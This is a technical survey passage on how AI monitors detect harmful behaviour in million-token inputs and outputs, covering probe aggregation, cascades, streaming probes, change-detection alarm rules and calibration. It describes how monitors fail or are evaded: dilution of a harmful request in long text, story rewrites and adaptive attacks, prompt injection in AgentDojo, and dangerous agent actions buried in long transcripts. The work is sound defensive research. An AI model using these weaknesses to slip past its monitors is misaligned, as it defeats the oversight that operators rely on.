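Suppose a probe scores 50 tokens of a million-token text at +4 and the other 999,950 at −1. The mean is (50 × 4 − 999,950) / 1,000,000 = −0.99975, almost the same as for a text with nothing wrong in it. With a threshold of zero, the mean would flag those 50 tokens only in a text shorter than 250 tokens, whereas the maximum score would flag them in a text of any length.

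The table gives each aggregator's score for this text, once with the 50 tokens in a row and once with them evenly spaced. The scores for the two attention rules are calculated assuming a single head that gives harmful tokens an attention score 5 points above the rest.

| Aggregator | Numbers kept | 50 tokens in a row | 50 tokens spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 3 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
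| Moving average, α = 0.5 | 2 | 4.00 | 1.50 |
| Rolling mean, 10 tokens | 12 | 4.00 | −0.50 |
| Rolling attention, 10 tokens | 21 | 4.00 | 3.71 |
| Maximum (MultiMax with one head) | 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Attention is meant to pick out important tokens, and in a 1,000-token text the same head would give a score of 3.43. In the million-token text, however, the 999,950 harmless tokens together outweigh the 50 harmful ones, even though each harmful token gets 148 times the weight of a harmless one. The score rises above zero only if the gap between the attention scores of harmful and harmless tokens is at least 8.5 points, compared with about 1.6 in the short text. Training on short texts does little to teach the probe such a large gap.

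Each scattered token in the last column is far from the others, so the column also shows what happens when a single harmless token scores +4 by accident. The maximum and the moving average raise a false alarm, and the rolling mean doesn't. The rolling mean therefore ignores stray tokens but also misses scattered evidence, and which of these matters more depends on how the behaviour shows up in the activations.

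### The Gemini study of million-token inputs

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested these rules on real activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026. Their probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which can closely resemble ordinary security work. For example, a question about how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 is harmless.

To make long inputs, the researchers had Gemini name public code repositories related to a short coding or attack request, then put code from those repositories around the request. The harmless inputs average more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's input limit. The researchers placed each attack request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The attack inputs closely resemble the dilution example, since each contains one harmful request in an enormous amount of ordinary code.

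The researchers trained most of the probes on about 3,200 examples, none of which were long inputs. They trained each type from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. They also set the thresholds on short inputs, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. For comparison, they included long inputs in the training data for one attention probe, and they also tested language models prompted to judge whether the input is an attack.

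| Monitor | Misses on long attacks | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Rolling attention (the selected probe) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention with long training inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% |
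| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.06% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.42% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 55.41% | 0.2% |

Plain attention and the mean both missed nearly every attack, as expected from the arithmetic. (The study's text describes attention as overtriggering on long inputs, but its figures show the opposite.) The rules that take a maximum over single tokens found every attack but also flagged a large share of harmless code, because among a million tokens at least one is likely to score high by chance. Rolling attention avoided both failures, even though it had not been trained on long inputs.

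These rates depend on both the probe and the threshold. When the researchers reduced the weight of a miss to a fifth, the selected probe missed 9.96 percent of long attacks and raised false alarms on 0.37 percent of harmless inputs. The 20-head MultiMax's false alarm rate fell to 23.4 percent, while plain attention still missed 92 percent. MultiMax's results also varied a lot between random starting points, so 82 percent shouldn't be read as a fixed property of the rule.

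Language models also had trouble with long attacks, though they don't dilute evidence in the same arithmetic way. Flash Lite, the smallest of the three, missed more than half of them. Across all the test sets, which are mostly short, the selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64 percent, compared with 2.04 percent for Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of Flash's cost. The uncertainty around the probes' errors is wide.

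Training on long inputs fixed plain attention probes, but it cost 22 times as much because the researchers had to keep swapping activations in and out of accelerator memory. The overall error was only slightly lower than that of the best probes trained on short inputs.

One of these designs came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It started from an attention probe, tried about 2,500 designs, and found MultiMax on its own early in the run. Its final design keeps the highest and lowest value of each head, so it still runs in one pass with two numbers per head. It missed 4.76 percent of long attacks, with a false alarm rate of 1.72 percent. This result is slightly less independent than the one for rolling attention, because the search used some long inputs to decide which designs to keep. When Kramár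 and colleagues resampled their training runs, neither design reliably beat the other.

The study has informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, but it tested monitoring only on inputs. The model read a million tokens written by someone else, and the monitor gave one verdict at the end. Kramár and colleagues didn't examine whether a probe could flag an output partway through, so they report no detection delays. A coding agent that drifts into harmful behaviour over 25 hours may also leave different traces from a harmful request pasted between repositories. The dilution arithmetic also applies to outputs, but the error rates might not.

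### Passing doubtful cases to a language model

A cascade combines a probe, which uses little compute, with a language model, which uses more. It lets a case through if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and raises an alarm if the score is above an upper one. The language model classifies the cases in between. The average compute per case is the probe's compute plus the language model's compute times the share of cases it receives.

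In the Gemini study, a cascade that passed about 8 percent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either Flash or the probe alone, though the error bars were wide. An appendix gives the share as about 3 percent for what appears to be the same setting. The study also reports a cascade that beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. A cascade can beat the language model alone because the probe is sometimes right where the model is wrong, and the thresholds leave those cases to the probe.

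To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start by sending every case to the language model. They then shift cases to the probe from both ends of the score range, always taking the step that adds the least error per call saved. An operator whose fixed budget falls between two pairs of thresholds could also choose randomly between them for each request. The researchers advise caution about this in misuse defence, since an attacker could resend a request until the random choice works in their favour.

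A cascade can't correct the probe's confident mistakes. If dilution pushes a harmful text's score below the lower threshold, the language model never receives the text. Each deferral also takes more compute when texts are long. If the monitor defers 8 percent of million-token texts, the language model reads an average of 80,000 tokens per monitored text, and the system must have stored the deferred texts.

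Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already tried this arrangement on Anthropic's classifiers. Kramár and colleagues report that their cascade achieved most of the language model's performance with little more computation than the probe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), also from Anthropic, describes a system that evaluates each response together with the preceding conversation and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that requires more computation. The paper reports that this system used 40 times less computation than its baseline classifier and refused 0.05 percent of production traffic.

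The probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* read every layer instead of one, so storing their training activations would take far more space. Anthropic's researchers recommend regenerating the activations during training. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes read only one layer, store theirs on disk. Once in use, both kinds of probe can score each activation as it is produced, without storing it.

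### Scoring an output while the model writes it

A streaming monitor raises an alarm the first time its running score crosses the threshold, so it effectively takes the maximum over time of whatever aggregator it uses, including the mean. If the 50 tokens scoring +4 come first, the running mean starts at +4 and the monitor raises an alarm, whatever follows. If they come after 200 or more tokens scoring −1, the running mean never rises above zero. A streaming mean therefore becomes less sensitive as a run goes on, and an agent's behaviour in the first minute affects it far more than behaviour in the twentieth hour.

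Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared probes and text monitors on outputs in this way. They used two known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and collected its harmful and harmless responses. Four probes read its activations at layer 48. One text monitor was a 7-billion-parameter model they fine-tuned on the same 20,000 examples used to train the probes. The other was Qwen3Guard-Stream, a 4-billion-parameter model built to check text as it arrives, which they used unchanged.

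Every monitor gave a new score every 32 characters. The researchers set each monitor's threshold from the highest score reached by each harmless response in a calibration set, so a false alarm at any point in a response counted. They then tested the monitors on 346 harmful and 172 harmless responses.

| Monitor | Miss rate | Median position of first alarm | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean | 9.2% | 29% of the response | 8.1% |
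| Probe, latest token only | 38.2% | 26% | 14.5% |
| Probe, rolling mean of 16 tokens | 8.7% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Probe, attention | 17.6% | 15% | 4.7% |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 42.5% | 16% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 5.2% | 3% | 5.8% |

Qwen3Guard missed the fewest harmful responses and caught them by far the earliest, while the rolling probe raised the fewest false alarms, flagging about 3 harmless responses to Qwen3Guard's 10. The calibration set contained only 28 harmless responses, and some of the resulting false alarm rates are far apart. A probe with a high false alarm rate in this table may just have got an unlucky threshold.

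The ranking was different on complete responses, so a monitor's score on finished text is evidently a poor guide to how well it works during generation. On complete responses, the fine-tuned text monitor nearly matched Qwen3Guard (0.995 against 0.996, where 1 is perfect), and the mean probe scored slightly higher than the rolling one. The fine-tuned monitor was trained on complete responses, which may explain why it did so badly on unfinished ones.

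The main limitation for long outputs is that the texts tested were short, with prompt and response together averaging about 440 tokens. If 50 of those tokens score +4 and the rest score −1, the mean rises from −1 to about −0.43, which a well-placed threshold can still detect. The good result for the mean therefore doesn't show that it would work on a million tokens. The positions in the table are how far into the response the first alarm came, not detection delays. Guan and colleagues point out that these positions don't show whether the alarm came before the harmful content.

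By their estimate, Qwen3Guard needs about 760,000 times as much extra computation as the rolling probe. That saving disappears if the probe has to run on replayed text instead of reading the activations during generation.

### A thousand probes at once

An operator may want to run many probes at once, one for each kind of behaviour. Each probe needs its own fixed weights, and its own working memory for every conversation in progress. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) reduced both the weights and the working memory.

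GateWatch uses the readable components, or features, of *Gemma Scope*'s sparse autoencoder networks. It treats each feature as a switch that is on when the feature's strength exceeds a threshold. Building a probe means picking a few informative features for the task and searching for a short logical rule that combines them, such as "feature A or feature B, and not feature C". The final probes used an average of 3.8 features and 3.5 logical operations.

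The aggregators are equally small, and are among the smallest possible one-pass summaries. A rule can test whether a feature is on at the latest token, has been on at any token, or has been on at least twice. The first two tests need one bit of memory each, and the third needs a two-bit counter.

On 24 classification tasks with Gemma-2-9B, GateWatch's probes took up 26.3 KiB each, 99.98 percent less than the 115,261 KiB for a probe that stores all 16,384 features. This comparison overstates the saving, because the larger probe stores many features it doesn't use. If it stored only the ones it needs, it would take up about 1.8 MiB, or 71 times as much as a GateWatch probe. An ordinary linear probe on the activations took up 112.6 KiB, only 4.3 times as much as a GateWatch probe.

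GateWatch reached 80.49 percent accuracy, compared with 81.66 percent for the full-feature probe and 83.84 percent for the best probe on raw activations. GateWatch read all 42 layers and every token, while the others read one layer at the last token. When limited to the same input, it scored 7.64 points below the full-feature probe. It did well when the answer depended on which concepts appeared in a text, as with spam, and worse when the answer depended on how two statements related. Detecting a contradiction between two distant passages also depends on how statements relate.

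The saving in working memory is more relevant to long outputs. With 1,000 probes reading all layers and tokens, GateWatch stored 0.98 KiB per request, while the neural-network and full-feature probes stored 439 to 588 KiB. The 588 KiB is the size of one average activation for each of the 42 layers (42 × 3,584 numbers × 4 bytes). The model also ran at 97 to 98 percent of its normal speed with GateWatch, compared with 66 to 81 percent with those other probes.

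Spanioli and David measured accuracy on fixed benchmarks, not on working agents. Their test with 1,000 probes measured only speed and memory, so some of the probes were synthetic. The "at any token" switches would also work less well on a very long output, because a switch stays on once it is on. If a feature comes on by accident once in 10,000 tokens, its switch will almost certainly be on by the end of a million, and the rule can no longer use it to distinguish one output from another.

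### Attackers who know how the probe works

In the experiments so far, nobody had searched for text that the particular probe being tested would miss. Kramár and colleagues came closer to this by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite short attack requests as stories, while another model checked that the responses were still harmful. Their selected probe missed 42 percent of the rewritten requests, while the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21 percent and Pro missed 34 percent. They conclude that their methods do little to reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They also tried giving attackers feedback over ten attempts, but this worked no better than repeating the first attempt ten times.

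Older work on activation monitors used "robust" in a narrower sense. Before large language models, engineers built these monitors mainly for image-recognition networks, such as those in self-driving cars. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2019), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded which neurons were on for each training image and raised an alarm when a new image produced an unfamiliar pattern. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2020), in *Outside the Box*, stored ranges of neuron values instead. Both summaries stay the same size however long the car drives. Cheng's *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2021) added a proof that an input sufficiently close to a training input never causes an alarm. This rules out false alarms from small disturbances to training inputs, but it doesn't show that the monitor catches attacks, and accepting more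 patterns as normal can only increase misses.

*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) addresses attackers who have a copy of the monitor. Such an attacker can privately test prompts against the copy until one evades detection, then use that prompt on the real system. Retraining a probe doesn't help much, because an attacker who trains their own probe on similar data finds nearly the same direction in the activations.

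In their method, the provider uses a secret key to generate a random direction for each monitored layer, then fine-tunes the model so that its activations point towards that direction during harmful responses and away from it during harmless ones. A second term in the training objective keeps the model's outputs close to what they were before fine-tuning. The monitor then measures how closely each token's activation aligns with the secret direction and averages the results, giving later tokens more weight.

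That average needs only a few running sums, so the method works in one pass. However, dilution still affects it. Each token's weight grows in proportion to its position, so the last 50 tokens of a million count about twice as much as in a plain mean, but they still carry only 0.01 percent of the total weight.

In a test of the watermark monitor on Qwen2.5-7B, an attack kept rewriting a prompt until it got past a substitute monitor. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the watermark monitor missed 37 percent of the harmful responses, while two published text monitors and an ordinary probe missed 79 to 93 percent. Combining several substitutes didn't help the attacker. Of 1,000 prompts, 16 got past four monitors with different keys, and 6 of those also got past a fifth.

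Another result in the paper makes the 37 percent less impressive. When the same attack was not adapted to the monitor, the watermark missed 68 percent of harmful responses, so adapting made the attack less effective. If each monitor faces the version of the attack that works better against it, the watermark still misses the fewest harmful responses, but its lead is much smaller, at 68 percent against 88 to 93 percent for the others.

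Fine-tuning reduced the model's scores on most of seven benchmarks. The largest drop was 2.2 percentage points, on a programming test. Aremu and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't query the real detector or get any feedback from it. That assumption fits a monitor that silently collects cases for later review, but not one that blocks commands.

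## Deciding when to raise an alarm in a long stream

A probe or a second language model can score every token, but the monitor also needs a rule for which scores justify an alarm. The simplest rule compares each score with a fixed threshold, so it runs a new test at every token. To limit false alarms to 1 percent of million-token runs, the false alarm rate per token must be about one in a hundred million, as calculated earlier.

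A rate that low is hard to verify. To be 95 percent confident of it, an operator would have to run the monitor on about 300 million independent harmless tokens without a single false alarm, and neighbouring tokens aren't independent. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that without independence the rate per run could lie anywhere between the per-token rate and that rate times the number of tokens. Gao therefore sets the threshold from the highest score in each harmless task, much as Guan and colleagues did with responses. The number of harmless tasks this takes is at least

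m = ln δ / ln(1 − α),

where α is the permitted false alarm rate per task and δ is the permitted chance that an unlucky calibration set breaks that limit. With both at 5 percent, m is 59. Lowering α to 1 percent raises it to 299. If each task is a million-token run, that is again about 300 million tokens, so the method saves no data. But now only the runs have to be independent of one another, not the tokens within them.

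### Adding up weak evidence

A fixed threshold on single scores ignores a long series of tokens that are each slightly suspicious. CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds such evidence up. For each token it computes a log-likelihood ratio,

ℓ_t = ln( p₁(x_t) / p₀(x_t) ),

where x_t is the token's score, p₀ gives the probability of that score on harmless text, and p₁ gives its probability on harmful text. The ratio is positive if the score is more common on harmful text. CUSUM keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

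S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ℓ_t).

It raises an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold h. The working memory is one number.

For example, suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless tokens and on 0.632 for harmful ones. The curves overlap so much that a random harmful token outscores a random harmless one only about 67 percent of the time. The ratio is then ℓ_t = 0.632 x_t − 0.2. Starting from zero, scores of −0.5, 1.5 and 0.1 take the total to 0, then 0.75, then 0.61. Harmless tokens lower the total by 0.2 on average, until it reaches zero, and harmful ones raise it by 0.2 on average. This average gain per harmful token, D, measures how much information a token carries, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

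If the scores are independent and follow the assumed distributions, the average number of harmless tokens before a false alarm is at least e^h, according to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019). *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) shows that the detection delay is roughly h/D. With D = 0.2, a threshold of 13.8 (the natural logarithm of a million) gives an average of at least a million tokens before a false alarm and a delay of about 69 tokens. Raising that average to a billion adds only about 35 tokens to the delay. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, for large thresholds, no other rule with the same average time before a false alarm has a noticeably shorter worst-case delay.

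The waiting time until a false alarm is roughly exponential, according to *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*. So if the average wait is exactly a million tokens, about 63 percent of harmless million-token runs will raise a false alarm, the same share as with the naive threshold. That may be acceptable if each alarm only sends a passage to a reviewer, but not if it ends a 25-hour job.

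### Betting against harmless text

E-processes bound the chance that a harmless run ever raises an alarm. An e-process can be thought of as the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets at every token that the text is harmful, at odds that give no expected gain while the text is harmless. Ville's inequality, from 1939, states that on harmless text the wealth ever reaches 1/α with probability at most α, so a monitor that raises an alarm at that level has at most an α chance of a false alarm over the whole run. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) illustrates the inequality with a gambler making fair bets, who has at most an even chance of ever doubling the money.

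To see why, suppose the gambler quits on reaching 100 dollars. Average wealth still can't exceed one dollar, because quitting early doesn't make a fair game profitable. If more than 1 percent of such gamblers reached 100 dollars, their money alone would push the average above one dollar.

When both distributions are known, the gambler can multiply the wealth at each token by p₁(x_t)/p₀(x_t). This bet is fair because the ratio's average on harmless text, summed over all scores, is Σ p₀ × p₁/p₀ = Σ p₁ = 1. The logarithm of the wealth is CUSUM's total without the reset. For a 1 percent bound, the alarm threshold is a wealth of 100. Since ln 100 is about 4.6, harmful text reaches it in about 4.6/0.2 = 23 tokens.

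This figure applies only if the harmful behaviour starts at the first token. After 500,000 harmless tokens, the logarithm of the wealth has fallen to about −100,000, and it takes about another 500,000 harmful tokens to recover. CUSUM avoids this problem with its reset. A gambler can avoid it by holding money back for later. In a run of a million tokens, the gambler could open a new bet at every token with a millionth of a dollar. Whichever bet opens when the behaviour starts then has to grow by a factor of 100 million, which takes 18.4 nats, or 92 tokens. The monitor doesn't have to track a million bets separately. If R is the combined wealth in all open bets and w is the stake for the new one, the update is

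R_t = (R_(t−1) + w) × p₁(x_t)/p₀(x_t),

which again takes one number.

CUSUM with h = 18.4 gives the same guarantee. Its total is the logarithm of the largest current value among one-dollar bets opened at each token so far. Each bet has at most an e^(−h) chance of ever reaching e^h dollars, so the chance that any of a million bets does is at most a million times e^(−h), or about 1 percent.

If nobody knows how long the run will last, the threshold has to rise with time. *High Probability Latency Sequential Change Detection over an Unknown Finite Horizon* (2024) uses a CUSUM threshold of ln(ζ(r) t^r / α) at token t, where r is any number above 1 and ζ(r) is the sum 1 + 1/2^r + 1/3^r + …. The table uses r = 2, for which ζ(r) is 1.645, and its delays are approximations for the bell-curve example.

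| Rule | Promise for harmless text | Delay if harm starts at once | Delay if harm starts after 500,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, h = 13.8 | At least a million tokens on average before a false alarm | 69 | 69 |
| Single bet, threshold 100 | At most 1% of runs ever raise an alarm | 23 | about 500,000 |
| CUSUM, h = 18.4 | At most 1% of million-token runs raise an alarm | 92 | 92 |
| CUSUM, rising threshold | At most 1% of runs ever raise an alarm | 68 | 157 |

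In theory, the much stronger guarantee adds only a few dozen tokens of delay. Some of that delay is unavoidable. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) proves that when a rule bounds the chance of any false alarm over a run, its delay must grow with the logarithm of the run's length. All of these figures come from theorems that assume independent scores with known distributions, and a language model's scores don't meet those assumptions.

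### One calibrated threshold

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) calibrate the whole alarm rule on recorded outputs, so they don't need known distributions. After each step, a second model called a verifier estimates the probability that the output is safe. A step can be a token, a line of reasoning or a reply in a conversation. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this probability falls below a threshold λ, so it doesn't need to store earlier scores.

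The researchers choose λ by *conformal risk control*. For each candidate λ, they count how many of n safe calibration outputs would raise an alarm at any step. If k of them would, λ is acceptable when

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the permitted false alarm rate, and they pick the highest acceptable λ. Because the count covers an alarm at any step, it needs no further correction for repeated testing.

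This bounds the false alarm rate on average over all the calibration sets the researchers might have drawn, but the rate could still exceed ε for the set they actually drew. A stricter version of the monitor, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), keeps the rate below ε for all but a chosen share of calibration sets. It needs a more cautious threshold, so it misses more of the cases it should flag.

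Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions with e-valuator, a method for stopping agents that are heading for a wrong answer (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, *E-valuator*, 2025). For each step t, e-valuator trains a small classifier on all t scores so far and uses it to estimate how much more likely those scores are in a failing run than in a successful one. If this estimated ratio were exact, it would be an e-process, and the threshold could be set to 1/α without calibration. Sadhuka and colleagues also offer a calibrated version whose guarantee holds even if the estimate is wrong. Like Gao's method, it sets the threshold from the highest value in each successful run.

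E-valuator's memory use is a problem on long outputs. It has a separate classifier for each step, and the one for step t has about t weights. A run of 1,000 steps therefore needs about 500,000 weights in total, and a run of a million steps would need 500 billion. To score a long output, it would have to divide the output into fewer, longer steps.

The first test used the MATH collection of competition problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90 percent of them and the much weaker Mistral-7B 26 percent, and a 7-billion-parameter verifier scored each step. The other two tests looked for harmful content, in single responses (FineHarm) and in conversations where people tried to provoke a model (Anthropic Red Teaming). The study shows its results as curves. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the study, gives these approximate values for a permitted false alarm rate of 20 percent:

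| Test | Caught, single threshold | Caught, e-valuator | Alarm position, single threshold | Alarm position, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| MATH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Anthropic Red Teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The positions are fractions of the output, averaged over only the cases that each monitor caught. A monitor that catches only the blatant cases therefore looks fast, which may explain part of the single threshold's lead on the red-teaming conversations.

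Every monitor kept false alarms within the limit except e-valuator with the uncalibrated threshold 1/α, which exceeded limits of 5 and 10 percent on Mistral's solutions. The quality of the verifier mattered more than the alarm rule. With false alarms limited to about 30 percent, replacing the verifier with Mistral's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra computation to obtain, reduced the share of wrong solutions caught from over 90 percent to around 50 percent.

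Sadhuka and colleagues had found a much larger advantage for the score history. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, with a permitted false alarm rate of 40 percent, e-valuator caught 78 percent of failing runs, while a calibrated threshold on the latest score caught 36 percent. However, the threshold's actual false alarm rate was only 12 percent, far below the permitted rate. One possible reason is that the verifier was a language model that wrote its probabilities as text, and it may have repeated a few round numbers. If many runs share the same lowest score, a threshold has to flag all of them or none. On MATH, with a different verifier and a permitted false alarm rate of 30 percent, e-valuator still stopped failing runs earlier, after 5.5 steps on average compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods. Neither study settles which rule is better in general, and neither tested outputs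 close to a million tokens long.

### Scores that repeat the same evidence

CUSUM's guaranteed average time before a false alarm can fall sharply when neighbouring scores are correlated. In an extreme case, each score appears ten times in a row, and CUSUM counts the same evidence ten times. A threshold of 13.8 then corresponds to only 1.38 nats of real evidence, and the guaranteed average drops from a million tokens to about four distinct scores, or 40 tokens.

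Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured the effect on real text, using 2,700 outputs from RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked the passages a model had made up. The detectors used 33 measurements per token, such as the model's token probabilities, and Itkin set their thresholds to allow an average of one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens.

| Detector | Share of onsets caught | Average delay when caught |
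|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 31% | 30.8 tokens |
| Decision trees, one token at a time | 40% | 17.9 tokens |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 24% | 11.5 tokens |

The shortest possible delay is, in theory, about 1.3 tokens, based on an estimated 3.5 nats of information per token. The network's scores carried only 0.78 nats, and consecutive scores had a correlation of 0.94. Most of the gain over the linear classifier came from better scores for individual tokens, and adding the scores up contributed only about 4.5 tokens.

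One false alarm per 100 tokens would mean about 10,000 false alarms in a million-token output. Raising the average gap between false alarms to a million tokens would require at least 13.8/0.78, or about 18, tokens of evidence before an alarm, even if the scores were independent. The made-up passages in this collection last about 11 tokens on average, so most would end before the alarm. CUSUM is better suited to detecting long-lasting misbehaviour by an agent than short false statements.

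Some monitors raise an alarm only after several flagged tokens in a row, to avoid alarms from stray scores. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested runs of 16 and 64 flagged tokens at a permitted false alarm rate of 5 percent. Requiring longer runs allowed a lower threshold, which flagged more tokens ahead of a failure, but the first alarm came no earlier because the monitor had to wait for the run to finish.

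### Harmful behaviour with no known distribution

CUSUM and the likelihood-ratio bet also need p₁, the distribution of scores on harmful text, which nobody knows for behaviour that hasn't happened yet. A wrong p₁ doesn't affect the false alarm guarantee, because the bet is fair on harmless text whatever p₁ is, but it can prevent detection. In the bell-curve example, suppose real harmful tokens average 0.316, half the assumed shift. The average gain per token is then 0.632 × 0.316 − 0.2, which is zero, so the total no longer tends to rise on harmful text. The gambler can hedge by splitting the dollar equally between ten guesses about p₁. The best guess then starts with ten cents, so the alarm needs at most 2.3 more nats of evidence, or about 12 more tokens at 0.2 nats per token.

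Some detectors replace the likelihood ratio with another score. *SafeDream* (2026), which looks for jailbreaks spread over several turns, converts each turn's risk score into log-odds, subtracts the average for harmless conversations and feeds the result to CUSUM. This needs no model of the attack, but the score is generally not a likelihood ratio, so the e^h bound doesn't apply and the threshold has to be set from data.

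*Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) makes a weaker assumption about harmless text, requiring only an upper limit on its average score. For example, if scores lie between 0 and 1 and average at most 0.1 on harmless text, a gambler can multiply the wealth by 1 + 2(x − 0.1) at each token, where x is the token's score. If half of the harmful tokens score 1 and the rest score 0, the wealth reaches 100 in about 11 tokens. *E-detectors* (2022) builds versions of CUSUM from bets like these and guarantees a minimum average time to a false alarm without requiring independent data.

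Correlation between scores still matters, because the next score must average at most 0.1 given all the scores before it. In a harmless history of a famous data breach, ten high scores in a row make an eleventh likely, so the bet is no longer fair. Raising the limit enough to cover such passages makes the monitor slower to react to real attacks.

### Calibration data that don't match

Calibrated thresholds work with any dependence within a run, but only if future runs resemble the calibration runs. Gao tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which web pages and other tool results contain hidden instructions for an agent. Probes read the agent's activations and predicted whether it would follow those instructions. Each case consisted of ten attempts, and an alarm on any harmless attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole case.

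With thresholds set for a 10 percent false alarm rate, the main probe raised false alarms in 18.7 percent of cases, and a version that also used text features raised them in 20 percent. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same source, the main probe would have had a 0.17 percent chance of doing that badly. Another probe ranked individual attempts well, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but at the 5 percent threshold it caught none of the 38 cases with a harmful attempt. On a second benchmark, Gao had only 23 independent harmless units, too few to certify even a 10 percent threshold, so the monitor never raised an alarm and its false alarm rate was automatically zero.

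Calibration data should also match the monitored outputs in length. A threshold calibrated on short responses can fail on long ones, as it did for the Gemini probes that took a maximum over single tokens. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests suspending the old calibration and rebuilding it when a change-point detector signals that the incoming data have changed. For a monitor of million-token runs, recertifying a 1 percent limit would then require hundreds of new harmless runs.

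### Bounding misses

A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies every bound on false alarms. To bound misses instead, Schirmer and colleagues calibrate λ on unsafe outputs, choosing the lowest value that keeps the miss rate within the limit. This worked on MATH, but the false alarm rate was high when the limit on misses was low, especially for Claude Haiku. Sadhuka and colleagues note that e-valuator could also control misses if successful and failing runs swapped roles.

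Both approaches need many labelled failures from the same source as future ones. Mistral gets about three-quarters of the MATH problems wrong, so it provides plenty. An operator who has seen an agent split a password only once has too few examples. An adaptive source can also change its behaviour after each block, so even a large collection of past failures may not resemble the next one.

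## Language-model monitors that read an output in pieces

Many models now accept a million tokens in one prompt, so an operator could give a language-model monitor the entire output and ask for a verdict. In the running example, this would take 328 GB of cache. The monitor would also have to notice and connect whatever matters across a million tokens, and models are worse at this than their context windows (the longest inputs they accept) suggest.

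*HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) points out that a model can support long inputs without handling them well. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma sells search software for language models, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but later tests by people without that interest found the same thing.

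How fast performance falls as the input grows depends on the task. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one model found individual facts perfectly in 28,000 tokens and combined evidence from many places with at least 90 percent accuracy, but its accuracy at following a chain of six dependent steps was down to about 30 percent by 16,000 tokens. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 11 models lost an average of 23.9 percentage points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens. The largest drop was in combining facts from several documents, where one model's accuracy fell from 93 to 61 percent. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that models usually checked facts less accurately at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens than at 2,000, even though the right evidence was always present. On the agent tasks in *LOCA-bench* (2026), most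 models solved over 70 percent at 8,000 tokens, but accuracy dropped quickly beyond that.

The newest models are much better at finding passages in long inputs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports 96.3 percent on a test that hides eight similar passages in inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, where the previous flagship scored 73.8 percent. But the older model also kept this skill at longer input lengths than its other skills, so the score is little evidence of whether Astra can follow a chain of events over the same distance.

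Martin and Roger, in *Classifier Context Rot*, tested whether Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, acting as monitors, could spot a subtly dangerous action by a coding agent. The models missed it 2 to 30 times more often when it came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity than when it stood alone. Actions in the middle of a transcript were the hardest to catch. The prompted Gemini classifiers described earlier also missed many attacks in long inputs, so a monitor may do better on shorter pieces.

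### Overlapping windows

The monitor can read the output in windows of W tokens, each starting s tokens after the previous one. It keeps only the highest score so far. With W = 32,000, the cache takes about 10.5 GB.

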